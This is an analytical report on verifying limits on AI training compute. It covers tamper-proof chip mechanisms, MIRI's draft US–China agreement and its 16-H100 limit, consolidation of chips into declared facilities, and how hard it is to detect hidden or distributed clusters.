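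Dalrymple's original idea was a chip that enforced an agreed set of rules by itself, with no exploitable bugs and no way to tamper with it. The chip would never have to report to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Governing twenty million scattered chips would then be no harder than governing twenty, so gathering them into a few facilities would only add cost and intrusion.

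Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't detect what someone intends to do with its results, and the same search for software flaws can help a company repair its systems or a criminal break into them. A new enclosure also couldn't be trusted completely, so inspectors would have to examine some chips in person, and they would need a register of owners and locations to find them. CNAS likewise thinks on-chip mechanisms would need ownership tracking and, in some settings, inspections.

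According to Aarne and Petrie, a register would be unnecessary only if the chips were perfectly tamper-proof, the rules stopped every violation, and nobody was worried about chips that lack the mechanism. They think the world might eventually meet these conditions, but not by the time governments first rely on FlexHEG.

The deeper problem is that the chip belongs to the party it is supposed to restrain, who can work on it in private for months and practice on spares. If opening an enclosure safely cost $10,000 per chip, a determined state would readily pay it, since it would add less than a third to the H100's launch price of about $34,000. Because the chips share one design, a method that works on one is likely to work on many.

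Inspections can reduce this risk. If inspectors examine one chip in a thousand and can always recognize tampering, they have a 99 percent chance of catching an owner who has altered 5,000 chips. This protects well against secret training runs, which need thousands of chips. The chance falls to 10 percent for 100 altered chips and 0.1 percent for a single one. Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. Against such theft, guards and cameras at the building matter more than sampling.

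In practice, FlexHEG looks more like something to put inside declared facilities than a replacement for them. The two ideas also overlap, because an enclosure could hold one chip, a server, a rack or even an entire data center, as Petrie and Aarne note. Larger enclosures are quicker to deploy because engineers don't have to fit them around each chip's design, but a single break-in exposes more chips. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

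### Who would trust the maker

For export control, the chips need only satisfy the exporting government, and foreign buyers can accept the terms or buy elsewhere. A treaty is much harder because China would have to trust a device that an American company designed and TSMC made, and the United States would have to trust an equivalent device from Huawei. It would be reasonable for each country to be suspicious. Aarne and Petrie, for example, recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

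Publishing the design would help, but it can't show that the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie want staff from each major bloc at the factories, random assignment of finished devices to buyers, and destructive testing of perhaps one device in a thousand. If a batch of 1,000 chips all had a hidden flaw, testing at that rate would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them, though the examiners would still have to recognize the flaw.

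Rival blocs could also each make a guarantee processor and put both in every device. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs disagreed, so neither side could secretly let its own chips break the rules. The second processor might raise the overhead from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent, and both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors. Either maker could also sabotage the other's chips by causing a disagreement. Three processors with a majority vote would avoid that, if the parties could agree on a third maker.

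Control of the licences raises a similar problem. If any one of five governments can issue a licence, each can exempt its own chips, but if all five must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. A majority rule avoids both problems, but a coalition could still shut down another state's chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects many states to reject remote shutdown for these reasons, and considers the politics less ready than the engineering.

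Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could instead bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed period, and give others proof they can check, if a rival did the same. No outside body would be able to switch the chips off. States could renew these commitments well before they expired, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning. But a country with its own chip factories could gradually leave any such arrangement by making new chips without the mechanism, and other governments would have to watch the factories to notice.

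## A draft US–China agreement that gathers chips into declared facilities

Chips that can enforce rules by themselves are still years away, so governments that wanted to limit AI training today would need inspectors and instruments in the buildings where the chips run. The most detailed plan for this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025.

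The draft agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to do it safely. Its drafters think learning how could take decades, and that building it too early could lead to human extinction. No government has adopted the draft. The drafters acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, and they describe its numbers as best guesses. They also acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and the US lead in AI, risk exposing sensitive information, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

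The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The two countries would initially make up its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. The rules on chips are meant to make these limits enforceable.

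### Article V and the 16-chip limit

Article V covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on jobs together over a network. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers are just within the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s also exceeds it, because each B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

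In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second limit of 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. This is meant to make it harder to spread a prohibited training run over many small sets of chips that are each below the limit. The change mostly affects newer chips, which have more memory. An H200 is as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so an owner could keep only nine H200s outside a declared facility.

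Each government would have 120 days from the agreement's start to locate all covered clusters on its territory and bring them into declared facilities. It would also have several continuing duties:

- **Register:** The government lists the location, type, number and connections of the chips in its covered clusters, with serial numbers where available. It updates the list at least every 90 days.
- **Transfers:** It gives 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, at home or abroad. The technical body has to approve the move, and inspectors may watch it.
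- **Destruction:** A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. Otherwise an owner could report good chips as broken and sell them.
- **Access:** Inspectors can visit every facility. The draft suggests that they should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.
- **Number of sites:** The government may not spread its chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the technical body can tell it to use fewer.

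The last duty would directly reduce the number of endpoints, but the draft sets no maximum number of sites and lets each member of the Executive Council veto the technical body's decisions. The United States has by far the most AI computing power, so it would probably have the most sites to close, and it could refuse to close any of them.

### The arithmetic behind the limit

The authors chose 16 by working out how long a small cluster would need to reach the training limits. The time *t* for a training run is

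*t* = *C* / (*N p u*),

where *C* is the size of the run in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, *p* is the peak speed of one chip, and *u* is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. The authors assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a *u* of 50 percent. For 16 chips and a run of 10²² FLOP, this gives

*t* = 10²² / (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

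A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred times larger and would take two years. The table gives the times for other cluster sizes and the day by which authorities should have registered clusters of each size under a schedule in the draft's appendix.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
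| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The paper describes its assumptions as realistic but optimistic. If chips ran at 40 percent of the H100's 16-bit speed, every run would take two and a half times as long, so 16 chips would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could reach the monitoring threshold within a week, which the draft accepts, but reaching the prohibited level would take the same chips two years. The register alone wouldn't stop a larger cheat. If 1,000 H100s disappeared the day after the register was updated, they could finish seven prohibited runs before the next update, so someone also has to watch the building between updates.

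### Whether the limit is too low

An obvious objection is that 16 chips are far too few to worry about. Training Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about a thousand years, and no model trained at that scale has caused a catastrophe. If the agreement aimed only to prevent training runs larger than Grok 4's, the same two-year standard would allow clusters of 8,000 H100s outside declared facilities.

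The disagreement is about the training limit, *C*, because the chip limit is proportional to *C* for a fixed *t*. Anyone who wants a higher chip limit therefore has to defend a higher training limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the low training limit on the grounds that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. The post compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

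MIRI also argues that better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that compute falls by a factor of three each year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, then in less than six years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as Grok 4, which took 500 times as much compute to train.

The draft also bans research on better training methods, so the right limit depends on how well that ban works. A limit of 16 chips is probably stricter than necessary if the ban succeeds, but will eventually be too high if it fails. The authors mention eight as a possible replacement.

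A low limit is also harder to enforce. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable" and says it did not give ease of monitoring much weight when it set the thresholds. The limit would still have legal value, because any larger undeclared cluster would be a violation, but inspectors can't be expected to find every one.

Sixteen H100s can also run a capable existing model, and the draft does little to prevent that. The authors judged that using the models of August 2025 would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Models have improved a lot since then. The authors accept that once someone trains a model that is dangerous to run, an agreement would have to control use as well as training, which would require more invasive measures.

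### How new chips reach declared facilities

Article VI covers chips that have yet to be made. Monitoring starts when factories make the logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, and continues through packaging, testing and server assembly until the chips are installed in a declared cluster. If the coalition can't monitor a factory, that factory has to stop making AI chips.

Sales of AI chips between member states would normally be approved, and sales to other countries would normally be refused. This would give countries a reason to join, since members could keep buying and using the chips under supervision.

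The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter than those for chips. A chip is useful for a few years, but a factory can produce new ones for much longer. The stricter rules address the risk that a country could join, build up a chip industry, and then leave. The United States and China would both have to approve any transfer of such equipment, even between members. The Executive Council could also cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. A cap would limit a country's capacity for *breakout*, a rapid move to use its chips for forbidden work before others can respond.

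Most of the factories are in Taiwan, whose diplomatic status makes it an awkward party to any treaty. The authors suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections without signing.

Article VI isn't fully consistent with the exemption for small sets of chips. Read literally, it requires every new chip to go to a declared cluster, so the number of chips outside those clusters could only fall as old ones wore out. But Article V requires governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales in case buyers combine their chips into larger clusters, which implies that small buyers could still get new chips.

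The draft agreement omits a register of every loose chip because its authors expect few to be unaccounted for once the clusters are listed. That may be true at first, but it would be a risky assumption if sales to small buyers continued. If the world's stock started at 20 million H100-equivalents and grew 2.5-fold a year, about 30 million would be added in the first year. If 1 percent of those went to small buyers, that would be 300,000, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour if somebody managed to collect and connect them all. A production cap would reduce the number, but registering every new chip at the factory would be better, and Article VI already puts inspectors there.

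### The staged schedule

The text of Article V gives every covered cluster the same 120 days. The appendix has a more gradual schedule that starts with the largest clusters:

- **Day 1:** Monitoring begins at all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Officials go to the major data centers to prevent anyone from taking chips out, and the sites keep operating.
- **Day 10:** Authorities have located and begun monitoring all clusters above 1,000.
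- **Day 100:** Monitoring covers all clusters above 100. Physical moves are under way, and international inspectors accompany the major ones.
- **Year 2:** Authorities have dealt with the remaining clusters, down to the limit of 16.

The two timetables conflict for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, and negotiators would have to choose between them. Owners are supposed to report even these clusters to their governments by day 100, so the extra time would presumably go to finding owners who hadn't.

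Starting with the largest clusters would cover most chips early because a few sites hold most of them. This assumes that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large items make up much of the total. The distribution was fitted to data on AI supercomputers. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 clusters of 100,000 chips, 1,000 clusters of 1,000 and 10,000 clusters of 50. Registering the 100 largest on day 1 would cover less than 1 percent of the clusters but 87 percent of the chips. The real figure may be similar, since five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power and probably keep nearly all of it in large data centers.

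Day 1 of the agreement would require years of preparation. Sending ten people to each of 500 sites would take 5,000 people, and BIS's enforcement unit has 299 positions. Under the proposal, before the agreement starts, governments would locate all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, train staff, and prepare buildings for the chips that have to move. AI companies could install monitoring equipment in advance, so that inspectors would only have to check it.

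The deadlines closely match the training times in the table, but only for the smallest clusters in each group. A cluster of 1,000 H100s that began a prohibited run on the first day would need 12 days to finish, and officials should arrive by day 10. The deadline is also day 10 for a cluster of 9,000 H100s, which could finish seven prohibited runs by then.

An alternative schedule in the draft's commentary is worse because it gives clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents ten days, enough time for about 85 training runs. A better schedule would have more steps, or require every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents to stop training until inspectors arrived.

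### Time to hide chips

The authors concede that a staged schedule could give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers. They answer that staging would let inspectors' workload grow as they become better able to find clusters, and that earlier arms agreements also worked within the limits of what governments could verify. Intelligence agencies would also have gathered information on other countries' chips before the agreement started, which would make it easier to notice if large numbers went missing.

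This defense is reasonable for the big data centers, where officials would be at the gates on the first day. It's weaker for small clusters, which are the easiest to hide and whose owners would have the most time to hide them. For example, 20,000 clusters of 50 H100s would hold a million chips, and hiding 1 percent of them would leave 10,000 outside the system. Somebody who gathered those 10,000 chips into one cluster could complete a prohibited run in 28 hours.

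So it isn't enough for the schedule to cover most chips quickly. The paper argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which is also why an agreement can't just monitor new chips and wait for the old ones to become a small share of the total.

A single 120-day deadline wouldn't solve the problem either, because a state that planned to cheat could start hiding chips during the negotiations. The authors expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after they wrote the draft, which would have given such a state ample warning. Governments could reduce the risk by recording who has which chips before treaty negotiations begin, and the authors recommend that they start tracking chips now.

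### Moving the small clusters

Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, under their current owners, if the coalition can secure and monitor them. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move into a manageable number of secured facilities. Their owners would keep ownership of the chips and could use them remotely for permitted work, such as running existing models. The draft has no general rule for the sizes in between.

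Moving small clusters into larger facilities would greatly reduce the number of sites to monitor. Those 20,000 clusters of 50 chips would fit into 100 facilities of 10,000 chips each. With a budget of $1 billion a year, a monitoring body could then spend $10 million on each facility, compared with $50,000 on each of the original sites.

The new facilities would need about 1,000 megawatts of power, or four-fifths of what Colossus 2 draws. The paper acknowledges that moving the chips could take longer than finding them because more capacity would have to be built. If construction fell behind, the chips could be switched off and kept in guarded storage, but their owners couldn't use them in the meantime.

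Another objection is that small owners would bear most of the disruption. Microsoft would have to admit inspectors to its data centers, but a university with 24 H100s would have to send its machines away. The authors reply that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s and that companies already rent computing power in distant data centers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a hobbyist would need 48 to 160 ordinary PCs to reach the 16-H100 limit.

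That is a good answer for hobbyists, but not for a hospital or a small company that bought its own server to keep confidential data in the building. One modern server already exceeds the limit, and the number of chips an organization can keep will fall further as chips get faster.

Under the draft, governments could help owners by subsidizing their electricity, buying their chips outright, or paying a lower price for broken ones. The US government could take property for public use under the Fifth Amendment, which requires it to pay compensation. At 2025 prices of about $31,000 per H100, buying the million chips in the example would cost about $31 billion. That would be a large one-time cost, whereas properly inspecting 20,000 separate sites would cost money every year.

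### Power over a centralized system

A government that knows where all the large clusters are, and can shut them down, has a lot of power over anyone who uses AI. The authors acknowledge that governments could abuse several parts of the draft, including centralized infrastructure, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. They suggest limiting the risk with shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

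Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. They expect that if the race to superintelligence continues, a private company will probably build it with little public oversight. One to ten people could then control the most powerful technology in the world.

This argument is more convincing to readers who think superintelligence is close and that its makers could control it, since they have more reason to worry about those ten people than about a chip register. Readers who think superintelligence is decades away would be accepting a real expansion of government power now to guard against a speculative danger.

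The reply also leaves out the more ordinary danger that governments could misuse existing models. The draft restricts training new models but lets governments keep running old ones, which are already useful for surveillance and propaganda. Foreign inspectors would be looking for prohibited training, so they would have no mandate to object if a government used its declared facilities to monitor its own citizens. Private ownership of the chips offers some protection, but probably not much where the government can give companies orders.

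### Whether the chips have to move at all

The authors believe that consolidation is currently "the only feasible option short of physically destroying" the world's existing AI chips. They argue that inspectors can't check what a chip is doing without knowing where it is, that current chips' security features are too weak to rely on remotely, and that owners could refuse to install firmware updates. An earlier version of the draft, with the same argument, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In that version, a single international agency would oversee the process. The current version gives more of the checking to the United States and China.

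Destroying the chips would be safer in one respect. The authors estimate that a country without chips or factories might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others plenty of time to respond to a breakout. But everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI, and the authors think monitoring can work well enough to avoid that loss.

The claim that consolidation is the only option matters less for large data centers, because their chips wouldn't move. It matters more for small clusters, which governments could instead register where they are and visit at random, which would be much easier on the owners. But an inspector who visits three times a year sees only three days of work, and 100 H100s could complete a prohibited run in the four months between visits. If 10²⁴ FLOP is the right training limit, the paper is probably correct that today's technology can't monitor clusters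 of that size one by one at a reasonable cost.

They concede that better on-chip mechanisms could eventually replace consolidation. Drawing on CNAS's work, they expect these mechanisms to take two to five years to develop, assuming the other side would cheat only in secret. Retrofitting existing chips might take another one to two years, for a total of three to seven years. The one-year retrofit estimate depends on governments already tracking the chips, so some of the work of consolidation would have to come first.

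Most other proposals don't gather chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found consolidation into monitored facilities only in MIRI's draft. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations, so the usual approach is to list the chips and inspect them where they are. A slightly looser count would include Scher and Thiergart's earlier report, another of the eight, which also advises governments to start centralizing chips.

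The MIRI draft also starts monitoring at a much lower level than the one at which two of the other proposals require a licence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, requires a licence at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* requires one at 10¹⁸, or about 1,000.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes consolidating training runs instead of chips. A partnership led by the United States and its allies would train frontier models at facilities with extensive security. Other large data centers would give auditors anonymous reports on how heavily their chips were used, and an international register with random audits would track the chips. Countries without an approved regulatory system couldn't import the most advanced chips.

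Belfield's plan is much easier to enforce because it aims to make frontier development safer rather than stop it. Its rules can focus on the five to ten companies that can afford the largest training runs. Belfield notes that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, let smaller developers catch up.

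## How small a hidden cluster can be found

The draft US–China agreement would open declared data centers to inspectors, but a government could cheat by not declaring some of its chips. Somebody would then have to look for *hidden capacity*, meaning AI chips in use that the monitoring body doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how much harder this search gets as clusters shrink.

They start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. That gives a monitoring body three problems to solve:

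- preventing escape, so that chips in monitored facilities never do forbidden work
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that new chips go only to monitored facilities
- detecting hidden capacity, so that no existing cluster above the limit stays outside those facilities.

They conclude that as the limit is lowered, inspectors will lose the ability to find hidden clusters first. Inspectors can check a chip in a monitored facility however low the limit is, and new chips come from a handful of factories. Even if someone could eventually build a small secret chip factory, it would be easier to find than the clusters that inspectors would have to look for by then. A building that houses a small cluster looks like an ordinary building, and there are far more buildings of that size to search.

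Most proposals concentrate on preventing chips from escaping monitoring. Two of the eight that the paper compares, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and a 2025 proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, include none of the paper's eight categories of detection method.

### From 100,000 chips down to 100

A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 100 MW and is easy to spot if nobody tries to hide it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the features that distinguish AI data centers in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses such images, a model of the cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate that one site in Nebraska has 237 MW of power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. Such estimates show that analysts can measure a site once they know roughly where it is. They are weaker evidence that analysts could find a secret one, because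 Epoch AI often learns of sites from news reports and company announcements.

Cooling is the best clue to a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 MW. The building needs only about 2,000 square meters, but it usually gets rid of its heat through tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A row of towers stands out beside a building that small, because in the United States 3 percent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

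Electricity records are less distinctive at this size. Data centers draw nearly constant power day and night, as do smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, so a 10 MW AI cluster could easily be mistaken for a small mine.

A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws about 1 MW, and its owner can cool it with the same air-cooled chillers that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use. About 3 percent of American commercial buildings have central chillers. Drones and aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites can, including from the side, but the pictures show only the outside of the building. A country can also refuse to let drones and aircraft into its airspace.

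A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning condensers outside. About 43 percent of American commercial buildings have similar cooling equipment. The cluster draws about 100 kilowatts, which is also unremarkable.

Other physical evidence helps little with a search. Most of a training cluster's distinctive network traffic stays inside the building, and the owner can disconnect the cluster from the internet. Seismic and acoustic sensors might detect the vibration of cooling equipment, even underground, but only if somebody places them near a site already under suspicion.

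Sales records and informants can reveal a cluster regardless of what its building looks like, but they become less useful as clusters shrink. At about $31,000 per chip, 10,000 H100s cost $310 million, which should leave a conspicuous trail of payments. 100 H100s cost $3.1 million, an ordinary purchase for many companies. Smaller sites also have fewer employees who could report them.

Money can encourage people to come forward. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. In one case, three informants received $83 million. But somebody who exposes a state's secret project could face prison, so the draft US–China agreement offers informants and their families asylum and help leaving the country.

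The draft rates each detection method by cluster size. The table compares its ratings for international inspectors with Koopmanschap and Barten's, assuming nobody is deliberately hiding the cluster. "Images" covers satellite and aircraft images.

| H100-equivalents | Images, Koopmanschap and Barten | Images, draft agreement | Power records, Koopmanschap and Barten | Power records, draft agreement |
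|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | work | very useful | work | very useful |
| 10,000 | work | very useful | partly work | very useful |
| 1,000 | partly work, from aircraft only | somewhat useful | partly work | not useful |
| 100 | fail | not useful | fail | not useful |

The two largely agree about images, but Koopmanschap and Barten took much of their framework from the draft, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

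The draft gives higher ratings to methods that rely on records and people. It rates supply chain tracking and whistleblowers as very useful to international inspectors looking for clusters as small as 16 H100s. It rates both lower for a government searching its own territory for clusters that small, even though the government would have better access to records and witnesses. This is probably because the ratings compare each method with the alternatives, and international inspectors have few. A method rated "very useful" could therefore still miss most small clusters.

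### How good the evidence is for 10,000

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open analysis. They cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies, with better images and other sources, might find smaller sites.

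A perfect detection rate also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings a program would wrongly flag. If it flagged one in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads to check. The draft agreement allows at most 20 visits to suspected sites, called *challenge inspections*, in each country per year. At that rate, checking 1,000 buildings in one country would take 50 years.

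The Executive Council could raise the limit, but it must also approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze such political obstacles or what governments would do after finding a hidden cluster. Their results therefore describe what a search could find if inspectors could go wherever the evidence led.

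### Deliberate concealment and the ceiling of a million chips

Wasil and colleagues list several ways a government could hide a secret project, including building underground, releasing waste heat into a large body of water, and buying chips through shell companies. A data center inside a power plant might never appear in the grid's records. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so a major military could probably find power for a secret cluster.

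Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and power records as only partly effective at finding 100,000 H100-equivalents that are being actively concealed, and ineffective at finding 10,000. They think hiding 100,000 would be difficult but can't rule it out, and they say the effects of concealment are very uncertain. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five months, while 10,000 would need four years.

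Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators could not trace about a million H100-equivalents to any owner, which gives a rough upper limit on hidden capacity.

A million H100s would draw about four-fifths as much power as Colossus 2, so nobody is likely to hide them all in one place. The million-chip ceiling is more useful as a limit on the total hidden across many sites, which could be ten clusters of 100,000 chips or a hundred of 10,000.

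Even as a total, the ceiling is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 extends to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. A state could also order a well-known company to hand over some of its chips. The ceiling also rises as more chips are sold. If 5 percent of the roughly 33 million H100-equivalents in existence by mid-2026 were untraceable, the ceiling would already be about 1.6 million.

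### Why the size that matters keeps falling

If better training methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *r* each year, a job that needs *N*₀ chips today will need

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ / *r*^*t*

chips after *t* years, assuming chips of the same speed and a run of the same length. Scher and Thiergart use a rate of three. A job that needs 10,000 chips now would then need about 1,100 after two years and 120 after four. In a little over four years, it would go from a size that satellites can probably find to one that looks like any other commercial building.

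Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute requirement is falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a 2-fold to 6-fold fall each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, finds that nearly all the evidence points to a fall of several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest amount of compute that any model has needed to reach a given benchmark score. Its headline estimate is a 60-fold fall each year, or a halving every two months. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version thought 60-fold was too high and threefold too low. The most recent summary is the range Barnett cites, 3-fold to 60-fold.

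| Yearly fall in compute | Chips needed after two years | Chips needed after four years | Time to fall from 10,000 chips to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2,500 | 625 | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1,100 | 120 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 280 | 8 | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 100 | 1 | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 3 | under 1 | 1.1 years |

These calculations may overstate the threat from small hidden clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement came from methods that work best in large training runs. Partly by extrapolation, it attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A small cluster would gain less from such methods, and progress might slow if an agreement stopped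 training runs from growing.

More efficient chips also make clusters harder to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. Epoch AI similarly projects that computing power per megawatt at Google's Omaha site will rise 2.7-fold by the third quarter of 2028. If satellites can reliably find only sites above 10 MW, they could miss a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents today and one of about 26,000 in two years. These gains matter less if monitors control new chips, because a hidden cluster would then have to use older ones.

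Because compute needs are falling, the monitor may also have to repeat its search for hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a single search, when the agreement begins, is enough if no new chips can reach hidden facilities. But suppose that search finds every cluster above 10,000 chips and misses one of 5,000. If training methods improve threefold a year, two years later those 5,000 chips could do work that would have taken 45,000 at the start. The monitor would then have to search again for smaller clusters, unless restrictions on research had slowed the improvement.

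An agreement covering only the most capable models would be easier to monitor. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers with the most compute also benefit from better methods, so they may stay ahead. Watching the largest clusters could then be enough. It would not be enough if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, because smaller clusters will eventually be able to reach that level.

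### Training across separate sites

Training across several sites weakens any limit set per site, because each site can stay below the limit while the total exceeds it. A monitor then has to look for small sites it could otherwise ignore.

Openly published work of this kind is still far behind the frontier but no longer trivial. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The run took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute but half the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each participant used eight B200s, or about 18 H100-equivalents, just over the size at which the draft would require monitoring.

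A later project, Orion-100B, has more parameters but uses much less computing power. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that an early training run reached about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data center. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* says the run used 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five US data centers. Together, these chips have about the computing power of 15 H100s. TAO Daily calls the run the largest publicly announced decentralized run, but at the reported efficiency, the chips would need about seven years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

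The gap with conventional training has not obviously narrowed. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that earlier models trained this way had also used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading centralized ones. But a state or large company would not have to rely on volunteers and ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centers before they turn to this approach, but a government trying to hide its training might turn to it sooner.

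Dividing a project among many sites also gives investigators more chances to find it. If each of 20 sites has an independent 5 percent chance of being discovered in a year, investigators have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. If each has a 1 percent chance, that falls to 18 percent. Finding one site would leave 95 percent of the chips hidden, but it would prove a violation, and the site's staff and purchase records could lead investigators to the others.

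Open-source researchers already have trouble with smaller sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that data centers below 100 MW could together provide significant computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that inspections for undeclared clusters become less effective when developers spread their work out, but that this would probably weaken whistleblower programs and chain-of-custody records for each chip less. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might be able to disguise it.

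### Following chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than data centers because even fairly large hidden clusters are hard to recognize. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and many existing data centers have that much capacity. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide such a cluster.

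Searching data centers would also waste effort, because more than 80 percent of the industry's electricity went to computing other than AI, according to a 2024 estimate. A rule that opened every medium-sized data center to inspectors would have them checking many irrelevant sites for AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Starting with the chips would spare many of these sites, which could make inspections easier for governments to accept.

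The remaining argument for tracking is that fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so monitors can count the chips before they are dispersed. A chip's record stays useful whether the chip goes into a huge data center or a shipping container. If the records are accurate, supply chain tracking is therefore the strongest way to address small clusters and training spread across several sites.

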